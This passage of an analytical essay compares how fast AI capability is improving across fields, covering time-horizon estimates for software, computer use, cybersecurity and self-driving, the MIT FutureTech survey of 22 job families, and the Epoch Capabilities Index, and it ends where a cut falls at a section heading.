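AI systems have also solved problems that no mathematician had solved. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values from a smooth starting state. In September 2026 OpenAI released a formal proof that they can. Another concerns percolation, the study of networks whose links are open or closed at random. An infinite connected cluster appears once the share of open links passes a critical point, and AI proved that no such cluster exists exactly at that point in grids of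 any dimension from two upwards. Chandra and colleagues note that in some cases the people prompting the AI had no formal expertise in mathematics.

Other results improved on human records. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it further, to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. One term in the previous bound had not changed for more than 80 years.

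These proofs show that AI has passed expert level on some of the hardest problems in the field, but they do not give a time horizon, because there is no record of how long people take to solve problems that they have not solved. A horizon also requires a success rate, and announcements of new proofs leave out the problems that a model tried and failed to solve. The FrontierMath score does include failures, but at 97.6% it is too high to show the problem length at which Astra would fail half of the time.

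### Computer use since 2025

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that humans take a median of about 112 seconds on its tasks and complete about 73% of them. The best systems at the time scored a little over 40%.

Models have since passed the human score. GPT-5.4 did so in March 2026, scoring 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, according to FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance*. In June, the leading models in a table by R&D World (2026) scored between 78.7% and 85.4%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best specialised agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

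These scores show that AI can do two-minute computer tasks more reliably than the people in the original study, but they do not measure whether it can do an afternoon of office work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long as in the first version. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old company website. It must read the rules, find the right amounts among receipts and bank records, copy the employee's details from an earlier claim, and respond to an email that arrives partway through. If the evidence conflicts, it should ask the user before submitting.

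In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these tasks, or 54.8% with partial credit. Its failures differed from those of earlier models. METR quotes OSWorld's finding that more than three quarters of those models' sampled failures involved clicking in the wrong place. On the new tasks, models could usually operate the software but forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing mistakes.

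By METR's method for single scores, a success rate of 20.6% implies a horizon of roughly 20 minutes, with a slope of 0.6 and a typical task length of 96 minutes. That may be too long, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. If those tasks take 30 minutes on average, these models' horizon is about 7 minutes. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Computer-use horizons were therefore still roughly 35 to 100 times shorter than software horizons, close to the ratio METR found in 2025.

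Scores rose quickly in the following months. Steel's *OSWorld 2* lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% of tasks completed and an agent from Simular, which helped create the benchmark, with 28.25%. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its test of Fable 5.1, so its result is not strictly comparable with the others. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit on the tasks that work offline, taking about 40 minutes per task. However, an agent can score high with partial credit and still leave most tasks unfinished. Simular's agent scored 73.0% with partial credit but completed little more than a quarter of the tasks.

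| Date and system | Tasks completed | Rough computer-use horizon | Software horizon for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, best models | Not applicable (METR's estimate from OSWorld and WebArena) | About 2 minutes | About 1 to 2 hours |
| June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 7 to 20 minutes | More than 12 hours |
| Autumn 2026, Simular's agent and Claude Fable 5.1 | 28.25% and 41.7% | 30 to 65 minutes | About 40 hours |

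On these figures, the time horizon for computer use has grown about as fast as the one for software but is still some 40 to 70 times shorter. It doubled four or five times in about a year and a half, or roughly once every four months. The estimate is crude because it joins two benchmarks whose tasks differ in more than length, and it assumes a slope that fits the short tasks in OSWorld 2.0 badly. If the current horizon is off by a factor of two or three, computer use is still well behind software, but the gap could be slowly closing or widening rather than steady.

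### Cybersecurity

Outside general software, cybersecurity has the most later estimates of time horizons. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks of hacking tasks. The best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Peters acknowledged in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) that each model had only one attempt per task.

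Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a larger study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that models' time horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. In *Import AI 452*, Clark (2026) quotes the study's finding that the best models had a horizon of 3.2 hours.

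The two studies' doubling times agree far more closely than their horizons, which rise from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours. That rise is five doublings, which would take more than two years at 5.7 months each, but the studies are less than one year apart. Much of the apparent jump must therefore come from differences in tasks and methods.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of hacking tasks, and experts have timed more than a third of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* mainly uses the 80% horizon. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software data give 4.2 months for the same period and success rate, so AI appears to be improving at nearly the same rate in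 both fields.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether a faster one had begun. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can read and write on each task. This limit understates what models can do, but without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In a separate test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show how often an attack on a well-protected company would succeed.

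### Self-driving

METR needed a different method for driving, because a journey doesn't divide naturally into a set number of tasks. It treated an hour of driving without a disengagement (the human driver taking over) as success at an hour-long task. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines drivers' reports with records from two phone apps. METR converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

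If a car needs help once every k minutes on average, and the risk of needing help is the same at every moment, its chance of driving t minutes without help is e^(−t/k). This equals one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. METR used this value of t as the 50% horizon and found that it doubled about every 20 months.

METR's result for Tesla probably understates the progress of self-driving. METR thinks Waymo, which operates robotaxis, is far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data the method needs. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017 without making clear what counts as an intervention. In other fields, METR tracked the best model from any company, so those results can't be fairly compared with the one for Tesla. However, Tesla drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, which would lengthen the measured horizon.

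A 50% horizon is also a poor measure of how close a car is to a competent driver. If the risk of needing help is constant, the 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a car with an even chance of driving for an hour without help can drive for only 52 seconds at 99% reliability. Tesla's cars still required supervision in September 2026. According to a Fortune headline printed beside Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026), Tesla's fine print requires the 93-year-old driver in its advertisement to watch the road.

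## Comparing progress across 22 job families

METR compared benchmarks whose makers chose tasks and scored answers in different ways, so some of the differences between fields may be differences between tests. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a single procedure for nearly all kinds of occupation in the United States. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports how often workers in 22 O*NET job families, from law to farming, judged AI's written work usable without edits. The group first released its results in April 2026 and revised them in July.

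### Crashing waves and rising tides

The title refers to two ways AI could become able to do people's work. In a "crashing wave," models suddenly become good at a narrow set of tasks. In a "rising tide," they improve gradually on nearly all tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues treat these as two ends of a continuum.

How much warning workers get depends on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model almost always succeeds at one-hour tasks and almost never at eight-hour tasks. A better model might raise success on four-hour tasks from 10% to 90% while hardly changing success on much shorter or longer ones. People whose work consists of four-hour tasks would have little warning. If success instead falls only from 65% to 55% between one hour and eight, a better model might add ten points at every length, and workers could see the change coming. According to MIT FutureTech's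 *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), METR found evidence of abrupt gains, or "crashing waves", but they are the exception across the economy.

Both pictures compare tasks of different lengths, not different fields. AI could improve evenly on short and long tasks in both law and sales, yet improve twice as fast in sales. Evidence of a rising tide therefore does not show that staggering between fields will be small.

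A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in individual tasks. If a new model starts to succeed at a tenth of all tasks, spread across all lengths, where its predecessor always failed, the average success rate rises by only ten percentage points. But for the people who do those tasks, AI goes from useless to competent in one step.

### How the survey worked

The team began with 18,786 O*NET task statements and kept the 11,768 that GPT-4 estimated a language model could speed up by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six short work scenarios for each task and checked that each scenario needed only a written answer, included the necessary information and covered a meaningful part of the task. The July results cover 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks.

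The team tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, from small versions of Llama 2 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Five of these models answered each scenario. To rate the answers, the team used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit people with at least six months' experience in the occupation. It did not tell them that AI had written the answers. The team discarded about a third of the data, for reasons such as failed attention checks or implausible task times, and kept more than 60,000 ratings.

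One person rated all five answers to a scenario on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view the work. A score of 1 to 3 means most or all of the work would need to be redone, 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing, and 7 or more means a manager could use it as delivered. A 7 is minimally sufficient, an 8 matches an average worker's output, and a 9 is better than that.

The tasks vary widely in length. In one, which a rater estimated would take a person five minutes, a restaurant's payment system has failed and someone has to write three bills by hand for a party of five. A $12 plate of calamari is half price and split between two of the bills, so each should include $3. One model put $6 on both, and the rater noticed factual errors in its answer. In another task, which takes a person about a week, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturing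 firm.

The standard is lower than in GDPval, whose professionals averaged fourteen years of experience. A worker with one year in a job might accept an answer that a veteran would reject. Each scenario had only one rater, so the survey cannot measure how often two workers would agree on an answer.

### What the short scenarios leave out

The survey could cover so many occupations because the scenarios were short, but they leave out much of the work. Each is about 150 words long and includes all the facts the model needs. One four-hour task, for example, is to prepare a project status presentation. The scenario gives the budget, the delays and the client's concerns, which a real project manager might have to collect from several colleagues. The models could not open files, use other software or ask questions.

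Answers could be at most 700 words long because each rater had to read five. A model could therefore complete the week-long leadership task with an outline of a page or two. A restaurant bill fits easily within the limit, so the limit probably simplifies long tasks more than short ones.

The initial screening raises the success rates because it removed the 37% of tasks, many of them physical, that GPT-4 judged unsuitable for any help from AI. If AI failed at all of these, a 60% success rate on the rest would amount to about 38% across all O*NET tasks. GPT-5 may also have written scenarios that suit language models. The raters confirmed that each scenario was realistic and representative, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

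The survey could understate how well AI performs. All the models received the same prompt and ran with default settings, and a model that can run code or search the web may do better than one that can only write.

Raters estimated the task lengths themselves, usually after reading the AI's answers, whereas METR measured many of its times by watching people work. Errors in the raters' estimates blur the relationship between task length and success, but they do not affect the overall success rate in a job family.

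### How success changes with task length

Like METR, the team fitted a logistic curve to the results. Its formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

where p is the chance that an answer scores at least 7 and T is the number of minutes the task takes a person. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. The constant α sets the height of the curve, and β is the slope, here the change in log-odds when a task takes ten times as long.

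For all 41 models together, α is 1.02 and β is −0.27. For a 15-minute task, log₁₀(15) is about 1.18, so

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.18 ≈ 0.70

and p is about 67%. The same calculation gives 61% for a task of two and a half hours and 54% for one of 25 hours. Success therefore falls by only six or seven points each time a task becomes ten times as long, a much gentler decline than METR found in software. Some of even this decline comes from differences between occupations. When the team allowed for those differences, the slope was −0.17.

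### How good the work was

Across all the models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. These averages include small and already old models, so they understate how good the best ones were. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, reports that about two-thirds of answers from the most capable models in the survey were usable.

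Thompson, who directs the group, points out that this average, like METR's 50% success rate, does not show whether AI does some tasks well every time or succeeds at each task only some of the time. The survey is poorly suited to distinguishing the two because models did not answer the same scenario repeatedly.

The survey also lacks a human baseline, because AI wrote all the answers. A rater who gives an 8 is comparing the answer with a remembered or imagined average worker. AI's 60% acceptance rate would be close to human performance if the same raters had accepted 70% of real workers' answers, but much further below it if they had accepted 98%.

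### Differences between job families

In the July results, success rates at the minimally sufficient standard, averaged over all the models, range from 49.8% in Legal to 69.0% in Installation, Maintenance and Repair. The table gives the rates for all 22 families in an earlier sample of 17,205 ratings.

| Job family | Ratings | Usable without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, Maintenance and Repair | 120 | 72.5% |
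| Construction and Extraction | 210 | 71.0% |
| Transportation and Material Moving | 245 | 70.6% |
| Personal Care and Service | 485 | 68.9% |
| Production | 185 | 68.6% |
| Healthcare Practitioners and Technical | 1,395 | 65.9% |
| Food Preparation and Serving | 835 | 65.5% |
| Building and Grounds Cleaning and Maintenance | 140 | 65.0% |
| Healthcare Support | 475 | 63.8% |
| Office and Administrative Support | 1,865 | 63.2% |
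| Sales | 855 | 62.6% |
| Farming, Fishing and Forestry | 40 | 62.5% |
| Community and Social Service | 720 | 62.2% |
| Protective Service | 210 | 61.4% |
| Educational Instruction and Library | 1,615 | 60.4% |
| Business and Financial Operations | 1,475 | 56.7% |
| Computer and Mathematical | 1,955 | 55.9% |
| Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports and Media | 1,035 | 55.2% |
| Architecture and Engineering | 580 | 52.8% |
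| Management | 1,920 | 52.7% |
| Life, Physical and Social Science | 595 | 51.8% |
| Legal | 250 | 46.8% |

Manual trades are at the top because the survey tested only the text-based part of each job. A mechanic might accept AI's written maintenance plan, but that doesn't show that AI can repair an engine. Written work may be a small share of the working day in these trades.

AI scored below its average in computer and mathematical work, although it does very well on other tests of software work. One possible reason is that the models could not run their code. Another is that GPT-5 had instructions to match each scenario to the occupation's typical education and training, which probably made programmers' scenarios harder than cleaners'. Programmers may also be stricter raters. The percentages show how often AI met the standard each occupation's workers applied, so they don't put the occupations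 on a common scale of difficulty.

The smallest families had very few scenarios. Installation, Maintenance and Repair had about 24, with five ratings each, for a total of 120 ratings. The standard error for this family is about 4 percentage points if all the ratings are independent, and about 9 if the five answers to each scenario always all succeed or all fail. The gap between the highest and lowest families was 25.7 points in the earlier sample and 19.2 points in July. A larger sample often narrows such a gap, because the highest and lowest results are partly due to luck.

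The slopes changed even more. In the earlier sample, Personal Care and Service had a slope of −0.93, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 37% on tasks ten times as long. In July, about half the families had slopes between −0.14 and −0.39, and the team could not distinguish the rest from zero. Success therefore falls somewhat faster with task length in some families than in others, but none of the clearly measured declines is now steep.

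### How fast the models improved

To measure the rate of progress, the team added the release date to the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T) + δ × R

Here R is the model's release date, in years since the start of 2023, and δ is the yearly gain in log-odds. For frontier models, α is 0.438, β is −0.308 and δ is 0.411. The odds of success therefore rise by about 50% a year. On a 90-minute task, the formula gives a success rate of 60% for a frontier model released in spring 2024 and 71% for one released in summer 2025.

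| Time the task takes a person | Success in spring 2024 | Success in summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 71% |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% |

The gains look similar at every length partly because the formula assumes a constant slope. The team tested this assumption by letting the slope vary with release date and found no significant change. Estimating each quarter separately gave similar results.

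Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The same coefficients imply that the task length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but the curve of success rate against task length is so flat that a small gain in success produces a very large gain in length.

"Frontier" is defined fairly broadly here. The summer 2025 group includes ten models, among them the small o4-mini, so the trend describes a set of good models, not just the best one at each date. A stricter definition gave similar results.

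The evidence on individual job families is less detailed. Mertens and colleagues compared models from 2025 with those from 2023 and 2024, using only tasks that both groups had attempted. The newer models improved by a similar amount in most families, though the gains were larger or smaller in some. Mertens and colleagues suggest that differences in task structure may explain the variation.

Sampling error may also explain some of it. If the number of legal ratings grew in proportion to the whole survey, there are now about 880. If those are split evenly between older and newer models, the standard error of the difference would be at least 3 percentage points, so an observed gain of 8 points could reflect a true gain of about 2 to 14. The survey is good evidence against very large differences in progress between the bigger families, but in the small ones AI could be improving twice or half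 as fast as average without the data clearly showing it.

The comparison of older and newer models suggests that AI advanced at similar rates in most job families. In *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray infers from the spread in performance from law to repair work that AI is advancing at different rates across occupations. But a difference in performance levels doesn't show a difference in rates of progress.

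### Newer models and larger models

AI developers can improve their models by making them larger or by changing how they train them. In the survey, larger size and a later release date had different effects on performance on long tasks. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The percentages below are calculated from the fitted curves.

| Models | 5-minute tasks | 40-hour tasks |
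|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 billion parameters | 64.6% | 49.9% |
| More than 100 billion parameters | 74.5% | 55.5% |
| Released in 2023 or 2024 | 64.8% | 46.8% |
| Released in 2025 | 72.5% | 56.2% |

Larger models do about 10 points better than smaller ones on five-minute tasks but only about 6 points better on 40-hour tasks. Newer models do about 8 points better than older ones on the short tasks and about 9 points better on the long ones. The pattern remains in an analysis that accounts for both size and release date, so it is not simply because many newer models are also larger.

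This suggests that progress on long tasks depends on more than model size. Newer models also differ in their training data and methods, and the survey does not show which of these changes helped. The comparison by size is also inexact because several companies do not disclose how large their models are. The team counted o4-mini as large and GPT-5 mini as small.

If developers had improved AI only by building larger models, its lead on short tasks would have grown, and it would have progressed faster in occupations made up of short tasks than in those with longer ones. Newer models have improved evenly on short and long tasks, so task length is less likely to make progress differ between occupations, at least for written work.

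### The projection for 2030

If the trend continues, frontier models will produce minimally sufficient work on most of the survey's tasks with 88 to 97% success by 2030, depending on task length. The projected success rates are 85 to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's, and 78 to 91% for better work.

The projection extends a trend measured over about 15 months by more than four years, assuming that the log-odds keep rising by the same amount each year. Because a logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%, each year adds fewer percentage points than the last. For a 90-minute task, the formula gives about 81% in November 2026, 90% in autumn 2028 and 94% at the start of 2030. The results near 100% depend on the shape of the curve, although the team obtained similar figures with another common curve.

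The curve also assumes that success rates can approach 100%. If raters would find fault with 10% of answers no matter how good they were, the survey's success rate would stall at 90% even as the models kept improving.

Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because developers may find it too expensive to keep increasing computing power at the recent pace, and progress in hardware and algorithms may slow. The newest models in their survey were released in August 2025, and results from later models show no sign of a slowdown. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months, compared with 131 days (about 4.3 months) in its January estimate. The best GDPval score rose from 47.6% to about 74% between models released about four months apart. Neither result measures success on the survey's tasks, and GDPval scores were already rising faster than the survey's,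 but these results make it hard to treat the projection as a maximum.

Faster progress would change the dates much more than the percentages for 2030. If the yearly gain in log-odds had doubled after summer 2025, frontier models would reach 90% on 90-minute tasks in spring 2027, about a year and a half earlier than on the original trend. Researchers could check whether progress has sped up by giving the same scenarios to models released in 2026 and having workers rate the answers by the same standard.

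## Checking whether fields really improve at similar rates

METR's comparison of benchmarks and the MIT survey both suggest that AI improves at similar rates in many fields, even where its current performance differs widely. That would matter a great deal for staggering. But a doubling time can hide large differences in progress, and testers may have measured mainly the fields where progress is fast.

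### What a doubling time measures

A doubling time depends on how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer, and on how quickly newer models improve. Let b be the slope per doubling of task length and δ the yearly gain in log-odds. When a task becomes twice as long, the log-odds of success fall by b. Newer models raise them by δ a year, so they make up for one doubling in b/δ years:

doubling time = b / δ

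For frontier models in the MIT survey, the log-odds fall by 0.308 when a task becomes ten times as long. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so b is about 0.093. The yearly gain is 0.411, and

0.093 / 0.411 ≈ 0.23 years, or 2.7 months.

If b were 0.6, the average slope on METR's software tasks, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of 17.5 months.

The formula can also be used to calculate the yearly gain from the doubling time. METR's January estimate for software was one doubling every 131 days, or 0.36 years. With a slope of 0.6, that implies a yearly gain of about 1.67.

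| Test | Slope per doubling | Doubling time | Yearly gain in log-odds | A 50% success rate one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, frontier models | 0.093 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 60% |
| METR's software tasks | 0.6 | 4.3 months | 1.67 | 84% |

AI's doubling time was shorter on the survey's tasks than on METR's, but its success on a given task improved about four times as fast on METR's. GDPval's rate of improvement falls between the two. The win rate of OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% to 39.0% over roughly the same 15 months as the survey's trend, a gain in log-odds of about 1.2 a year.

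The two ways of measuring progress can give opposite results even within the survey. The doubling time was shorter for work better than an average worker's (1.6 months) than for minimally sufficient work (2.7 months), but the failure rate took longer to halve (3.2 to 4.5 years, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years). Because the curves are so flat, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

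Doubling times would be especially misleading for comparing job families, because they would differ even if every family progressed at the same rate. If every family had the same yearly gain of 0.411, the slopes in the July results would give doubling times of 3.4 months in Personal Care and Service, 1.2 months in Office and Administrative Support, and about two weeks among healthcare practitioners. Legal would have no doubling time, because its estimated slope is slightly positive.

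METR's result for computer use is better evidence that success rates rose at similar speeds in software and computer use than that task lengths did. The result assumes that OSWorld has the software slope of 0.6. If the true slope is 0.3, the horizon for computer use doubled about twice as often as METR estimated. But applying one slope to both fields roughly amounts to comparing their gains in log-odds, and that comparison is less sensitive to an error in the slope.

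### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data with all the models pooled together and found a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as the −0.27 in their own survey. That is a steepness of about 0.33 per doubling. METR's figure is higher, at 0.6, because METR fits each model separately. If a weak model starts to fail at one-minute tasks and a strong one at one-hour tasks, a single curve fitted to both is flatter than either model's own curve.

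The curves for the survey's individual models are mostly about as flat as the pooled curve, so pooling does not explain why the survey's slope is so low. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only changed the slope from −1.08 to −0.99, so very short tasks don't explain it either.

Errors in the raters' estimates of task length probably explain a little of the difference. Flattening a slope of −1.08 to −0.27 would require the typical estimate to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. Smaller errors would still make the estimated doubling time too short, because they flatten the slope without reducing the yearly gain. If the true slope were twice as steep, the doubling time would be 5.4 months.

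If raters wrongly accept some bad answers and wrongly reject some good ones, the slope and the yearly gain shrink in about the same proportion, so the doubling time stays about the same. But success rates appear to improve more slowly than they do. For example, if a random 20% of the judgements were wrong, the true yearly gain would be about 0.7, still less than half of the gain on METR's tasks.

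Mertens and colleagues think the main reason is the kind of work. In their mathematical model, a task is a chain of steps in which one fatal error ruins the result, and the slope depends on how quickly that chain grows as tasks get longer. A programmer who misdiagnoses a fault at the start may waste all the work that follows. A leadership programme also has many parts, but one weak session does not spoil the others.

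The survey's 700-word limit may also have flattened the curve by simplifying long tasks. Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit should instead have hurt performance most on long tasks, making the curve steeper. They also note that 84% of answers were under 600 words.

Whatever the cause, the gap between the two slopes is mainly between tests rather than fields. The survey's computer and mathematical tasks had a slope of −0.29 per tenfold increase, close to its overall average and far from METR's result for software. Comparing METR's rate for software with the survey's rate for law would therefore show a large difference even if AI were improving equally fast in both. The survey's comparison of newer and older models on the same tasks is better evidence for similar rates because it does not depend on the slope.

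### Whether capability has equal steps

A more basic objection to the finding is that AI capability has no scale with equal steps. Temperature has one, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores can rank models, but a rise from 20% to 30% may come from a minor fix and a rise from 80% to 90% from a major advance. If so, it is unclear what it means to say that AI improved equally fast in two fields.

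One reply is that human working time supplies the missing scale. An hour is the same length in law as in software, and employers already pay for work by the hour. In its January note, METR defends the time horizon as an intuitive way to compare AI with people.

Each extra hour of time horizon does not necessarily reflect the same gain in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the seven hours gained between these two versions would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Counting doublings avoids this implausible result, because the gain is then only a little over one doubling. But the choice of doublings is a convention. People often need many times longer for a problem that is only somewhat harder, so steady gains in ability could appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

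There is also direct evidence that doublings are unequal. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as they lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes. METR also warns that doubling the time horizon does not mean twice as much automation, because an AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix.

The objection is strong against claims such as "AI has become twice as capable," but weaker against comparisons between fields. If AI goes from five-minute tasks to one-hour tasks in the same number of months in two fields, it has progressed equally fast over that range in both, whatever scale we use to measure progress. This assumes only that human time means the same thing in both fields.

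Software and computer use can be compared over a similar range of time horizons. The software horizon took 23 months to rise from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4, in March 2023, to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The computer-use horizon took about 18 months to rise from about 2 minutes, in March 2025, to between 30 and 65 minutes, in autumn 2026. These figures are rough, but they suggest that AI crossed this range at least as quickly in computer use as in software. Comparing the two fields' doubling times in the same year is riskier, because software was then on a different part of the scale.

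Testers only need to know whether AI's work is better or worse than the experts' to tell when it reaches expert level, so that date doesn't depend on equal steps.

### Which fields have tests

Researchers can compare rates of improvement only in fields where someone has built a test. According to METR's January note, most benchmark developers, including METR, mainly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. This is sensible, because a test that every model fails for a decade provides little information, but it makes fields where AI improves slowly less likely to have a test.

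Suppose the best model succeeds at 10% of tasks in each of two fields. It needs a gain of 2.2 in log-odds to reach 50%. If the first field improves at METR's software rate of 1.67 a year, that takes about 16 months. If the second improves at the MIT survey's rate of 0.41 a year, it takes more than five years. A developer who wants a test that will be useful for the next two years would choose the first field. Someone who later surveyed the published benchmarks would see rapid progress in all of them.

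The cost of scoring has a similar effect. Fields with many verifiable tasks are cheap to test, and developers can also improve AI in them easily by training models on such tasks. METR acknowledges in its comparison of benchmarks that these effects may have led it to observe only the faster fields. It also does not know whether AI is improving more slowly at ordinary work than on benchmarks or only performs worse at it. If AI only performs worse, the measured rates of improvement are still correct.

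In METR's comparison, only the result for Tesla's driving system did not come from a benchmark, and that system improved much more slowly than AI did elsewhere. One company's cars are weak evidence, but the slower improvement is what we would expect if benchmarks tend to cover fields where AI improves quickly. Commercial interest can add to this bias. GDPx, for example, covers fields that its makers chose for their value to AI companies.

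There may be some selection in the other direction. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would help hard fields get noticed. But a low score at release does not mean that progress will be slow, as the rapid rise in APEX-Agents scores shows.

The MIT survey drew its tasks from O*NET and did not select them for fast future progress, so a bias toward fast-improving fields can't easily explain why it found similar gains in most job families. But it covers only written work, and AI may be improving more slowly in physical work.

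### The Epoch Capabilities Index

New models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) summarises this shared improvement by giving each model a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and can compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark suits both.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

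expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, which measures how quickly scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, using models that have taken several of the same benchmarks. If models that do well elsewhere get low scores on a new benchmark, the calculation gives that benchmark a high difficulty. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

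Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 | ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | About 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | About 13 |

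A gain of ten ECI points adds 0.8 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. Measured in log-odds, models therefore improve 2.6 times as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML, even though the index gives them a single rate of progress. One index can fit the benchmarks well even when they improve at very different rates, because the formula gives each benchmark its own slope.

The slopes cannot show whether AI is improving faster in one field than another. Epoch AI links a benchmark's slope to how much its questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, models will quickly go from failing most of them to solving most of them, even if progress in the field is ordinary. Rapid progress in the field would produce the same pattern.

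The index does not settle the dispute about equal steps either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this follows from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same type of S-shaped curve. The *FAQ* adds that other things people care about may not increase linearly with ECI points. For example, when the index was launched, METR's time horizon roughly doubled with every five points.

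### What the general factor leaves unexplained

Epoch AI used principal component analysis to see how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models (the first component), then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component explained about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, so a model that scored high on it tended to do well on every benchmark. The second component was borderline statistically significant, and the rest looked like noise.

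The true share could be higher or lower than half. Random variation in scores lowers the measured share. But few models have been tested on every benchmark, and Epoch AI filled in the missing scores from the five most similar cases, which may make models' results look more consistent than they are.

The second component was positive for work that involves acting on a computer, such as OSWorld, and negative for video questions and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found the same strengths and weaknesses using a separate index for each field. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of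 their general scores.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" case, they have many unrelated abilities, which all improve because developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

If the deep explanation is right, AI should improve even in fields that developers neglect, where there are few customers and little training data. If the contingent one is right, AI could fall far behind in those fields while the fields with benchmarks continued to improve together. Epoch AI treats Claude's pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data,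 though training on such data might also improve performance in other fields.

### Why moving together does not mean moving equally fast

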